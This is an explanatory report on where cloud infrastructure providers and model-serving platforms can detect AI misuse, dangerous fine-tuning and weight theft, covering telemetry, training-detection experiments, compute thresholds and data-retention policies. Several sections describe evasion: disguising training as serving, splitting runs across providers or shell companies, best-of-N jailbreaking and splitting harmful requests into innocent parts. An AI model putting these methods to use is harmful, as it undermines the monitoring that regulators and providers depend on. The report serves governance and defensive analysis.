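# Where in the Cloud Stack AI Misuse Monitoring and Model Weight Security Can Be Enforced

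## The layers of the cloud and the three things to be controlled

Cloud computing means renting out computing power, storage and software over a network. Most large AI models run in the cloud because the specialised chips they need are expensive and work best in buildings that hold thousands of them. Several companies are usually involved in providing a chatbot. One owns the machines, another may run the model, and a third sells the product. Governments and researchers have looked to these companies to limit dangerous uses of AI and protect the models from theft, but what each company can do depends on its place in this chain.

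*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues for using the companies that own the machines to secure the models in their buildings, record who uses how much computing power, verify what large customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. But the proposal concerns very large workloads and leaves aside services that offer a ready-made model. Those services should be considered too, because most people use models through them.

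### The layers, from the ground up

The data-centre owner is at the bottom of the stack and supplies the building, electricity, cooling and guards. Some owners fill the building with their own servers. Others lease the space to a company that brings its own, and know little more about that tenant than how much power it draws and who enters the building.

A bare-metal provider owns servers and rents them out whole, and the customer installs all the software, from the operating system up. The provider still controls its network, as Heim and colleagues point out. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, runs bare-metal clusters without a hypervisor (the program that divides a server into separate virtual computers) and uses special network hardware to keep its customers apart. The *Shared Responsibility Model* of Crusoe, another AI cloud, describes a less clear division, in which the provider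 also runs the control software that manages a customer's cluster of servers. The provider therefore knows more about the cluster than one that only rents out the machines.

A virtual-machine provider uses a hypervisor, which lets several customers share one physical server without seeing each other's data. Each virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the US government's standard definition, classes this as "infrastructure as a service", in which the customer controls the operating system, storage and applications, and the provider controls what lies beneath them. Bare metal fits the same description, so "infrastructure provider" covers both.

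One level up, a model-serving platform runs the model. Customers send it requests and get answers back without managing a server. Examples include Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI, and the interfaces that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run for their own models. Microsoft places one set of safety filters at this level to screen the text going into and out of the model. Many platforms also fine-tune models on examples that customers supply.

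The application host is the company closest to the public. It writes the standing instructions that the model receives before each user's message, attaches any documents the model should consult, and manages user accounts. CoreWeave's *Shared Responsibility Model* distinguishes a "client", who rents from CoreWeave, from an "end user", the client's customer who connects to the client's service.

The model developer may or may not run any of these layers. It trains the model and can then serve it, license it to a platform or give it away.

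Cloud companies call the division of security work between themselves and their customers "shared responsibility". AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* assigns security "of" the cloud to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, and security "in" the cloud to the customer. For example, AWS patches flaws in the software that hosts the virtual machines, while the customer has to patch flaws in the operating system they install on those machines.

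AI adds more parties. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), aims to make exactly one party accountable for each component. In its example, an attacker uses cleverly worded input to trick a customer-service chatbot into revealing personal data from a connected database. The model developer is accountable for the model's weakness to such tricks and for documenting it. The cloud platform is accountable for keeping the damage from spreading to other customers, and the application developer for the missing checks on what the chatbot could reach. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is accountable for having classified the data properly beforehand.

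These documents are a good guide to who controls what, but a poor one to who should monitor whom, because they are written for customers who want to be safe. On rented infrastructure, for example, CoSAI makes the customer responsible for the model's guardrails and monitoring. That is sensible for a bank, but it means that a customer building something dangerous is responsible for monitoring itself.

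One company may also occupy several layers. Google designs AI chips, rents out machines through Compute Engine, serves models through Vertex AI, trains the Gemini models and sells Gemini as a finished product. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, found that the infrastructure giants often supply the intermediate services too. An operator's layer therefore depends on what it controls in a given transaction, not on which company it is. Google sees far less of a customer's work when it rents out virtual machines than when it operates Gemini. When a developer owns its data centres, there is no independent cloud provider. Heim and colleagues worry that the developer and provider roles may then collude, and suggest direct inspections or whistleblower schemes to make up for the lack of an outside check.

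### Weights, fine-tuning and the three problems

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. To run the model, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. This doesn't change the weights. During training, the computer repeatedly compares the model's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Fine-tuning continues this process on a finished model with a smaller set of examples. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a model on its own letters so that it learns to write in the hospital's style.

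Whoever has a copy of the weights can do all of this without asking anyone. Three problems follow.

The first is misuse of a running model, as when somebody asks a chatbot for help breaking into a company's network. The evidence is in the requests and answers, and to some extent in how an account behaves over time. A company that never sees the text has to guess, which is hard because a machine does much the same computation whether a request is harmful or harmless.

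Dangerous fine-tuning teaches a model a harmful skill or removes its tendency to refuse harmful requests. It leaves traces in the training examples and in the resulting model. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of controlling deployed models and found that fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside the model. Controls outside the model, such as a platform's filters or its power to close an account, can survive, but they help only while the altered model stays on a platform.

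Weight exfiltration is theft, and it is visible in data transfers, when a large file, or many small pieces of one, leaves a place it should not leave. The model's conversations with users don't help detect it. A developer whose weights are stored on rented machines wants the cloud company to stop the thief and will gladly cooperate, whereas a customer who is misusing a model or stripping its safeguards does not want the company to intervene. Exfiltration is not a concern for open-weight models, because anyone may download the weights.

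The three can also occur in sequence. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can fine-tune away its refusals and run it on rented servers, where neither the developer nor any model-serving platform can see how it is used.

### One chatbot by four routes

Suppose a small firm sells a chatbot that helps laboratory staff plan their work, and one of its users starts asking how to make a virus more dangerous. Who could detect this and who could stop it depends on how the firm gets its model.

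In route (a), the firm sends each question to the developer's own interface. The developer runs the model, so the question passes through its systems, where it can screen the text. It knows the firm as a paying account but does not know the user unless the firm passes on identifying information.

In route (b), the firm reaches the same model through a cloud's model-serving platform. The cloud runs a copy of the model, receives the questions and can suspend the firm. AWS reserves this right in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. The developer may also get the text, depending on the model and the date. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that this model's launch terms required prompts and outputs to be sent to its developer, whereas those from earlier models had stayed inside AWS. According to AWS's later documentation, AWS keeps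 the retained text itself and does not share it.

Routes (a) and (b) can look alike to the buyer. When AWS (2026) announced Claude Fable 5, it offered the model both on Bedrock and through "Claude Platform on AWS", which Anthropic operates and AWS bills for. A firm that pays AWS for its model may therefore be using a service that Anthropic operates.

In route (c), the firm downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented virtual machines, acting as its own model-serving platform. The model's developer receives no questions and has no account to close. The infrastructure provider knows how many AI chips the customer has rented and for how many hours. It may be technically able to see more through its hypervisor, unless confidential computing prevents this, but reading a customer's data is not part of the service.

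Route (d) is the same on bare metal, except that there is no hypervisor. The provider still controls the network cable and the power switch, and physically holds the disks.

| Route | Who holds the prompts | Who holds the weights | Who knows the end user | Who has an off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Developer's own interface | The firm and the developer | The developer | The firm | The developer, for the model or the firm's account; the firm, for a single user |
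| (b) Cloud's model-serving platform | The firm and the cloud; for some models the developer too | The cloud (a working copy) and the developer | The firm | The cloud, for the model or the firm's account; the developer, by withdrawing the model; the firm, for a single user |
| (c) Rented virtual machines | The firm | The firm, on the provider's storage; anyone else who has downloaded them | The firm | The firm; the provider, by stopping the machines or closing the account |
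| (d) Rented bare metal | The firm | The firm, on the provider's servers; anyone else who has downloaded them | The firm | The firm; the provider, by cutting the network or power or closing the account |

"Holds" is a loose word for prompts, since some platforms process text without storing it. Only the column on end users stays nearly the same in every case, because the firm that runs the chatbot is the only company sure to have dealt with the person asking. Even that firm may have only an email address for them.

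The off switches differ in precision. The firm can close a single user's account. The developer in (a) and the cloud in (b) can block a single request or close the firm's whole account. The infrastructure provider in (c) and (d) can take away the machines, which shuts down the chatbot and anything else the firm was running on them.

### Four tests

Whether a layer is a good place to control any of the three problems depends on four things: whether the company at that layer can observe the problem, whether it can act on it, whether the law permits it to act or a government can compel it to, and how easily the customer can move elsewhere.

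Heim and colleagues judged that infrastructure providers could probably tell large-scale training from large-scale running of a model, and estimate how much computing either used, from telemetry they mostly already have. Providers could not check the code or data without seeing it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers misuse that takes unusually large amounts of computing, such as an automated hunt for software flaws, and finds it uncertain whether even this would stand out to a cloud provider. A smaller workload such as the laboratory chatbot certainly would not. For models on a serving platform, the same paper suggests automated monitoring that keeps and inspects particular logs only when a precise filter has flagged them.

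Heim and colleagues rated cutting off an account as highly feasible for infrastructure providers, and already common. But they found that providers could not shut down one particular model on a customer's machines, again because they cannot see which model it is. Ansari is more encouraging about the platforms, where fifteen of the twenty controls rely on technology already in commercial use. However, that readiness depends on a cooperative deployer (the company that puts the model into service) and a user of no more than moderate skill. On routes (c) and (d) the deployer is the laboratory firm itself, so the controls depend on its good will.

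On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security authorities, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic objected publicly but complied the same day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everybody because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return to its own services the next day, and to AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's platform "as quickly as possible". A government can therefore make a developer switch off a hosted model within hours, but Anthropic could not have cut off access this way if the weights had been public.

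The third test covers both the legal power to compel and the risk that a provider breaks the law by looking. The usual objection is privacy. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains*, critics have called know-your-customer rules for cloud providers incompatible with privacy regulation.

The last test may be the most damaging to controls at the bottom of the stack. A firm that loses its account on route (a) or (b) also loses the model, unless another platform offers it, but a firm on route (c) or (d) can copy its weights to a new provider and continue. Heim and colleagues answer that a developer who wanted to hide a frontier training run would have to spread it over more than ten providers, which would be slow, awkward and hard to conceal. That is persuasive for a training run of that size, but a chatbot for laboratories needs only a few servers, which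 many companies in many countries will rent out. The firm can also leave the cloud altogether. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) includes the case of an organisation that hosts its own AI on a self-contained machine on its own premises, with no provider involved at any layer.

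## What infrastructure providers can learn without reading customer data

An infrastructure provider has to measure how customers use its machines so that it can bill them and keep the machines running. These measurements contain none of the text that passes through a model. On rented virtual machines and bare metal, where requests don't pass through a model-serving platform, these measurements are most of the information the provider has about what customers are doing.

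### The signals

The billing record contains a name, an address and payment details, along with technical data such as the IP addresses the customer logs in from. Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six commercial providers and studied companies' privacy policies, warn that customers can fake much of this. To find out who really controls an account, a provider also needs know-your-customer checks.

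The type and number of chips are much harder to fake, because the provider supplies them. A customer with a single eight-chip server can't train a very large model in any reasonable time, but one who asks for tens of thousands of AI chips joined by a very fast network probably intends to train one.

Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours the customer rents them. They set an upper limit on how much computing the customer can have done with that provider. The actual amount may be much lower, since rented chips can sit idle.

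The provider runs the network, so it already knows the network layout, meaning which machines can exchange data and how fast. Chips that train a large model together constantly send one another partial results, so two machines with no fast link between them are unlikely to be working on the same model.

A chip draws more power when it is working, but the increase isn't proportional to the work done, so a provider has to calibrate each type of chip before using its power draw to estimate computing. The pattern over time can also help distinguish training from serving a model to the public. Training tends to keep chips steadily busy, whereas chips serving the public have busy and quiet periods as users come and go.

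Traffic volume covers both the data that machines send to each other and the data that enters or leaves the cluster (a group of linked machines). A large training run produces heavy traffic inside the cluster but little in or out, while a chatbot exchanges small amounts of data with the internet all day. Providers already meter traffic into and out of the cluster, and some charge for it.

All six signals remain available on bare metal, because the provider still bills the customer, runs the network and supplies the electricity. The provider loses the readings from inside the server, such as how busy each chip's processing cores are and how quickly data moves through its memory. Heim and colleagues rate these readings as difficult to collect on bare metal. The customer controls the operating system, so the provider would have to trust the customer to report them accurately.

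If the firm with the laboratory chatbot rented eight chips, its provider would see a modest bill, more power use during working hours and little network traffic. The provider could see the same pattern from a chatbot that books dental appointments.

### The 2024 proposal

The idea of using these signals to regulate AI comes largely from Heim and colleagues, who compare cloud companies to banks. Governments already require banks to check identities, keep records and stop illicit payments. Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. Investigators could consult the records after an incident, and providers would check, among other things, whether the measurements fit what customers say they are doing.

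The ratings differ a good deal between the roles. Record keeping was rated highly feasible because providers already do it. Security was rated feasible against opportunistic thieves but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. Within verification, checking identities and recognising very large workloads were both likely to be feasible. Checking finer details, such as which data a customer trained a model on, was not, because the provider doesn't see the customer's code or data. It can't shut down one particular model for the same reason. Confidential computing might eventually let customers prove such details without revealing anything else.

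In the proposal's example of how verification could work, a provider lists the clusters it offers that could train a frontier model and runs known workloads on them to learn what each workload looks like. It then asks customers who rent these clusters to declare what they will use them for. Software compares each declaration with measurements of the customer's workload, and staff investigate when the two disagree or the result is unclear. This is easier than identifying an unknown workload because the provider only has to test a specific claim.

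Heim and colleagues used a US executive order from October 2023 as their case study. The order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and set in motion rules that would make cloud companies report such runs by foreign customers. The government revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that the order at least showed that reporting by cloud companies was workable, though nobody had tested the accuracy of that reporting against customers trying to evade it.

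Ansari's paper sorts twenty hardware-level mechanisms by how close they are to use. Billing records and coarse power monitoring are deployable now, as is software that recognises training if customers cooperate. Tamper-resistant counters inside the chip would tally operations without relying on anyone's software. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop these counters, which would then take another four years to become widespread. Ansari also found no systematic test of how well workload recognition works when workloads are deliberately disguised, and no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power draw. Two experiments later in 2026 began to fill these gaps.

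### Telling training from serving

Workload classification means using measurements alone to work out what type of job a machine is doing. For AI, the main question is whether the customer is training a model or serving one (running a finished model for users).

Training a model and running it both pass data forward through the model, but training then works backwards through it to calculate how each weight should change, and updates the weights. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward one. Training on a piece of text therefore takes roughly three times as much energy as running the model on it.

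The often-cited 95% accuracy figure doesn't measure how well a classifier separates training from serving. Heim and colleagues cited it for classifiers built on the MIT Supercloud dataset, a collection of measurements from a university computing cluster, and Ansari repeated it as the accuracy "in identifying AI training". But *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) explains that all 3,430 labelled jobs in the dataset were training runs. The task was to use a minute of readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, to tell 26 kinds of neural network apart. The paper's best classifier scored an impressive 93%.

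The 2026 experiments tested that directly. Rahman and Tajdari used readings that Nvidia's chips already report through software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a probe around a chip's power cables. Both teams also disguised training as other work and checked whether a classifier could detect a disguise it had not been trained on.

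| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Nine readings a second, including power, temperature and memory use | Electric current, ten million times a second |
| Hardware | Nine models of Nvidia chip, in groups of up to eight | One Nvidia H200 chip |
| Material | 1,404 runs of training, serving and non-AI work | 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks, plus 680 of disguised training |
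| Overall accuracy | 98.2% (training or not) | 97% (training, serving or non-AI), without disguises |
| Detection of the hardest unfamiliar disguises | 43–87% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |

These results are good, but a provider would still have to handle false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a false-positive rate of 3.06%, so it would wrongly flag about 31 of every 1,000 readings from machines that weren't training. If only a handful of customers were secretly training, most alarms would be false. Heim and colleagues had worried that even a 5% error rate might be too high when an alarm could lead to a report to a regulator. A provider can reduce the problem by taking repeated readings, asking the customer for an explanation, or setting the classifier to flag only clearer cases, although it would then miss more of the actual training.

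Bare metal creates a more basic difficulty because the customer controls the operating system, and could report invented readings or replay old ones from a harmless job. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the customer doesn't control the host's operating system or hypervisor, so the 98.2% figure doesn't carry over to bare metal unless the chip itself protects the readings from tampering, as they recommend.

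An external probe avoids this weakness because the customer's software can't alter it. A bare-metal provider owns its servers and could presumably fit probes itself, although Gargiulo and Kulp had in mind an outside auditor checking on a data centre's operator. Fitting them to tens of thousands of chips would be a large project, and the method has worked on only one chip so far. Every training recording also contained at least one complete weight update, which is the easiest part of training to recognise. Accuracy may be lower when a short recording misses the update.

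The four disguise strategies in the probe experiment cut training speed by 28% to 69%. That would be a serious problem for a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, but someone fine-tuning a small model might be willing to wait an extra day. In both experiments, the hardest disguise to detect mixed a lightweight form of fine-tuning with ordinary serving. By contrast, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran across several chips, where communication between the chips provides extra evidence. The method therefore works best on large training runs and worst on small fine-tuning jobs, which need little computing power.

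Even with a perfect classifier, the provider would not know what the model was learning. A hospital training a model to write in its house style could produce the same power trace as a criminal training a model to stop refusing requests.

### Counting operations

Compute accounting estimates how much computing a customer has used. The unit is the operation, a single multiplication or addition of two numbers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the usual formula:

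operations = peak speed × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second, and utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. Take a customer who rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% utilisation:

10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) × 10^4 ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations

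The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This customer would pass that threshold after about 29 days, and the 10^26 threshold in the revoked US order after about 290 days.

Only the number of chips and the seconds come straight from the invoice. Peak speed depends on the chip and the precision of the numbers it uses, since most AI chips work faster with less precise ones. The provider may have to guess utilisation, especially on bare metal. If the true figure were 30% or 50% instead of 40%, the total would be 2.3 × 10^25 or 3.9 × 10^25. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would need around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, the formula gives about 38,000 chips. Such an estimate is accurate enough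 to identify the largest customers, but not to determine whether a customer was just above or below a legal limit.

The result is also a total for the customer, not for a model. Our customer could have used all 3 × 10^25 operations for one training run, for fifty experiments, or to answer questions from the public. A provider needs workload classification to tell these apart.

Important models may also fall below the threshold. If a developer found a way to train a leading model with fewer than 10^26 operations, a provider watching only for larger runs would miss it, however accurately it counted operations. Heim and colleagues recommended that regulators keep re-evaluating the threshold as AI develops.

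Lowering the limit might catch such a model, along with many more ordinary customers. It would still not account for what happens after training. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small model can match larger ones when it uses more computing on each answer. In one example, a model with only four billion weights performed about as well as larger reasoning models, including a version of OpenAI's o3-mini. Judged by its training operations alone, the model would seem far less capable than it is in use.

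### Splitting work between providers

A customer can also stay below a threshold by using several providers. If a developer divides a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations equally among three clouds, each provider records 4 × 10^25, which is below a threshold of 10^26. People who study AI regulation call this "compute structuring", after the practice of breaking a bank transfer into smaller sums to avoid a reporting rule.

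The developer could use the three clouds one after another, moving the partly trained model from each to the next. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers look at the rate of computing as well as the total. A customer who rents enough chips to cross the threshold in a normal training run would then attract attention even if they left after a month.

Using the clouds at the same time is harder because the parts of the run have to keep exchanging updates, but it is becoming easier. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes methods that need much less communication. When the model INTELLECT-1 was trained over the internet, the parts of the run synchronised only once every 38 minutes. According to the paper, providers could look at how much data a cluster exchanges with outside addresses, but this would probably be difficult unless they share information with one another.

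Heim and colleagues' reassurance that evasion would take more than ten providers depends on where the threshold is. They assumed that it would lie just above current models and that the next generation would need about ten times as much computing, so each provider could host at most a tenth of a new run without crossing it. The reassurance is weaker if a leading model needs less computing than they expected. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, a developer who could build one with fewer wouldn't need to split the work at all, and one who needed 2 × 10^26 would need only three providers.

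Seferis and Fist are more optimistic about detection in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, which relies on assumptions about cloud providers' abilities that they consider realistic. Rahman and Tajdari note that this detection depends on each provider recognising training on its own machines, so it has the same weaknesses as workload classification.

Financial and procurement records may also reveal covert AI development. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that secretly developing a model on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would cost roughly $441 million under the restrictions of one proposed international agreement. Investigators could look for purchases of that size. This could help them find large projects that buy their own hardware, but it would help little with a customer who rents a few servers from each of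 several clouds.

Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits" to combine the providers' separate totals. They wrote for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls on AI chips. Each cloud provider would collect its allocation logs and billing records, apply the formula above to every covered customer, and check the result against the chip-hours billed. It would report the totals to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. To limit the intrusion, the audits could be restricted to customers above a certain size in high-risk countries.

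Reports to a regulator could reveal that a customer has split its usage among several providers, which no single provider could see. Avellar and Grunewald also want providers to share warning signs directly, as banks do to detect fraud. Both arrangements work only if someone recognises that accounts at different providers belong to the same customer. If the customer used a different shell company for each account, its usage won't be added together and won't look suspicious.

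Timing is another weakness, because a customer could finish a 90-day run before the next half-yearly report. The audits would therefore be better at establishing what had happened than at stopping it. The paper rates the idea as new, of medium effectiveness and relatively invasive. It also acknowledges that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of computing, in which case even a complete set of totals would miss them.

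*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording a data centre's traffic without showing its contents to the inspector. A device on every cable connecting the data centre to the outside world would compute a hash of all the data that passes through. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the data. Any change to the data produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the data.

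The inspector receives only the hashes, while the data centre's operator keeps the original data. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random and demands the data behind them. The operator sends it to a separate secure facility, which checks that the data matches the hashes and reruns the computation to see whether the operator described its work truthfully. The inspector doesn't need to check everything, because if the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

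This could help with training runs split across data centres, because the parts have to exchange updates over the monitored cables. An operator could encrypt or disguise an update, but would later have to account for it. The data centres needn't belong to the same company, although a site without the device would leave no record of its own.

For this design to work, somebody has to guard the building to make sure that no unmonitored cable or radio link leaves it, and the operator has to store the original data for as long as the rules require. The device would make it hard to get the results of a secret computation out unnoticed, but it wouldn't prevent the computation itself. Rerunning AI computations exactly is a difficult problem that Cankaya and colleagues leave to others. They designed the system for an operator that serves its own model. On rented machines, the customer would hold much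 of the original data, so the provider couldn't answer the inspector's questions without the customer's help.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report on checking compliance with future AI treaties, judges that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years with a serious effort. One of its schemes also relies on installing purpose-built hardware. Such hardware may be worth its cost for a treaty covering a few dozen enormous sites, but it seems unlikely that every company that rents out AI servers would install it to find a customer who needs only eight chips.

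## How model-serving platforms monitor use, and who holds the records

A model-serving platform receives the text of every request, so it has the direct evidence of misuse that an infrastructure provider lacks. But many customers don't want anyone to keep their requests, and the retention rules for the strongest models changed several times in 2026.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose the laboratory firm runs its chatbot on Claude Fable 5 through Amazon Bedrock, and a user asks how to make a virus spread more easily. The firm's software sends the question to Bedrock under the firm's account.

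Bedrock first checks whether a firm has agreed to let AWS keep its text. If the firm hasn't, it gets an error message and the model never receives the question, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Some models have stricter access conditions. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, as open only to approved partners.

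Next, a classifier, often a small AI model, scores the question for signs of harm. Microsoft's filters do this in real time, against set thresholds. A platform can send a flagged question to another model instead of refusing it. When AWS launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said harmful prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and health would go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The firm's user would probably get a reply from Opus 4.8, and the firm would pay that model's price for it.

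After sending the reply, the platform either discards the text or stores it. AWS stores all Fable 5 inputs and outputs for up to 30 days. For OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock, it stores only traffic that a classifier flags.

Software then looks for patterns across the account's requests. Microsoft's system looks for recurring content or behaviour and has an AI model review a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs. Employees step in where necessary, but they can open only text that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern. They look up individual requests from a secured computer after a manager approves. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes similar limits. Only a small group of approved reviewers has access, and each access is recorded in a log that they can't alter.

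If the platform still suspects misuse, it contacts the customer. AWS emails the address on the account to ask what the customer is doing, and may suspend the customer if it has broken the terms or doesn't reply. A customer that doesn't check that address could therefore lose its service. Microsoft can also slow down a customer's requests.

The email goes to the firm because the platform doesn't know who the user is and often can't tell whether ten worrying questions came from one person or ten.

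### What a single exchange can't show

A classifier that judges each request separately will miss some attacks, however accurate it is. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of passing the filter, 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. The classifier would have labeled the successful request harmless, so the attack could be recognized only from the similar requests around it, and only if someone had kept a record of them.

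An attacker can also divide a project into innocent-looking parts. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user asks about weaknesses in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A company's own security staff might ask either question. Together, the questions look more like preparation for a break-in, but they could still be legitimate, which is one reason to have a person review them.

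Stolen accounts are a third case. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the attempted misuse the company has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers. Because the thief's requests arrive under a legitimate customer's name, a monitoring system needs a baseline of that customer's normal behavior to detect the theft.

Under zero data retention, the platform doesn't store a customer's text after returning the answer, which removes most of this history. The real-time classifier still runs, so the platform can block an obviously dangerous request, but it has no stored text from earlier requests to compare the next one with.

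Zero retention also has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lets the company keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even for customers with zero retention. These exceptions help little with the attacks above, because the retained conversations are mostly ones that already looked suspicious on their own.

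Customers still have good reasons to want zero retention, since text that nobody has stored can't leak. Banks, hospitals and law firms handle information that only certain people may see, and many have promised their own clients not to pass it on.

### Amazon Bedrock's change of terms

Monitoring for misuse is also harder when one company trains the model and another serves it, because the developer knows most about how people attack the model but the platform has the conversations.

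For a long time, AWS favoured privacy in Bedrock. It describes the service's design as "zero operator access", meaning its own staff can't read customers' text. By default, Bedrock stored no prompts or outputs and sent none to the model's developer. According to InfoQ, this guarantee got Bedrock through many companies' legal and security reviews.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched on 9 June 2026 with different terms. To use either model on Bedrock, a customer had to switch its account or project to a mode named "provider_data_share", which allowed 30-day retention of all prompts and outputs, with possible human review by Anthropic. AWS's launch post warned customers that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

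Anthropic's reason was that these models could do more damage and that some attacks show up only across many requests. It described the policy as deliberately conservative and promised not to use the text for training.

Chris Farris, writing for the security research firm Securosis, objected that Bedrock's whole value had been as a neutral party between customers and developers. He also pointed out that Anthropic became a "sub-processor", a further company handling personal data on the customer's behalf, so customers had to revise contracts and privacy records before using the models. Hospitals' agreements on health data were with AWS and might not cover Anthropic. A German user quoted by InfoQ called the change a "deal breaker".

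Farris also worried about the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it. AWS is also an American company, which weakens this objection somewhat. The larger change was that 30 days of text would now be stored, and authorities could demand it from whichever company held it.

Farris was angriest about the launch. One command changed the setting for an entire account, and anyone with the right key could send it. AWS gave security teams no notice and published its instructions for blocking the change only after the launch. AWS wrote that the text would leave AWS, while Anthropic's support page said it would stay there. Farris suggested that both statements could be true if Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read the text in AWS's storage.

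Free Press Journal reported that Microsoft kept Fable 5 from employees using its internal version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, while its lawyers studied the retention rule.

These critics objected to who would hold the stored history and how little warning they got, but none showed that it was useless for catching attackers. AWS later changed who holds it. Its documentation from October describes provider_data_share as a "legacy" setting that no longer causes AWS to share anything. The replacement, "aws_review", keeps the text inside AWS for up to 30 days, and AWS staff carry out the human review that Anthropic requires. Accounts still on the old setting are treated the same way.

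As of early December 2026, the position on Bedrock was as follows:

- Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 require aws_review. AWS stores all traffic and does not share it with Anthropic.
- Claude Opus 4.8 stores nothing, even if the customer's account would permit it.
- OpenAI's closed models have flagged traffic stored for up to 30 days.
- The Mythos models don't appear in AWS's list of models that need aws_review, but Anthropic's own policy imposes 30-day retention on them on every platform.

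This is a reasonable compromise on privacy, but it makes patterns of misuse harder to find because Anthropic can't compare the text of a Bedrock customer's requests with text sent to its own interface. An attacker who uses both leaves part of the history with Amazon and part with Anthropic, much as a developer can split a training run between clouds.

### Monitoring without letting the developer read

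In September 2026 Anthropic announced a different solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators classify as important to the global financial system.

Under this programme, customers can keep the stored text in their own cloud account, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of it for stolen credentials and signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons. When they find something, they alert the customer's staff, who investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the text. Customers can choose customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review separately.

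Anthropic doesn't charge for the programme, but the customer pays its cloud provider for the storage and takes on the work of checking alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells security managers that "the alert queue is now yours to staff".

Sending alerts to the customer makes sense when the suspect is an intruder or a rogue employee, but much less so when the customer itself is misusing the model. The programme's safety therefore depends heavily on whom Anthropic admits and on the real-time classifiers and enforcement systems that still apply to everyone.

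Eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention while they wait for the full system. On Bedrock this lasts until 31 December 2026, after which AWS will again store all their traffic for up to 30 days. When AWS set out these terms, it still described customer-held storage and keys as planned, but by December Anthropic's documentation for its own interface listed the programme as a working option. The temporary exemption covers a customer's internal business applications, so our laboratory firm, which sells its chatbot to outsiders, would need separate terms with Anthropic.

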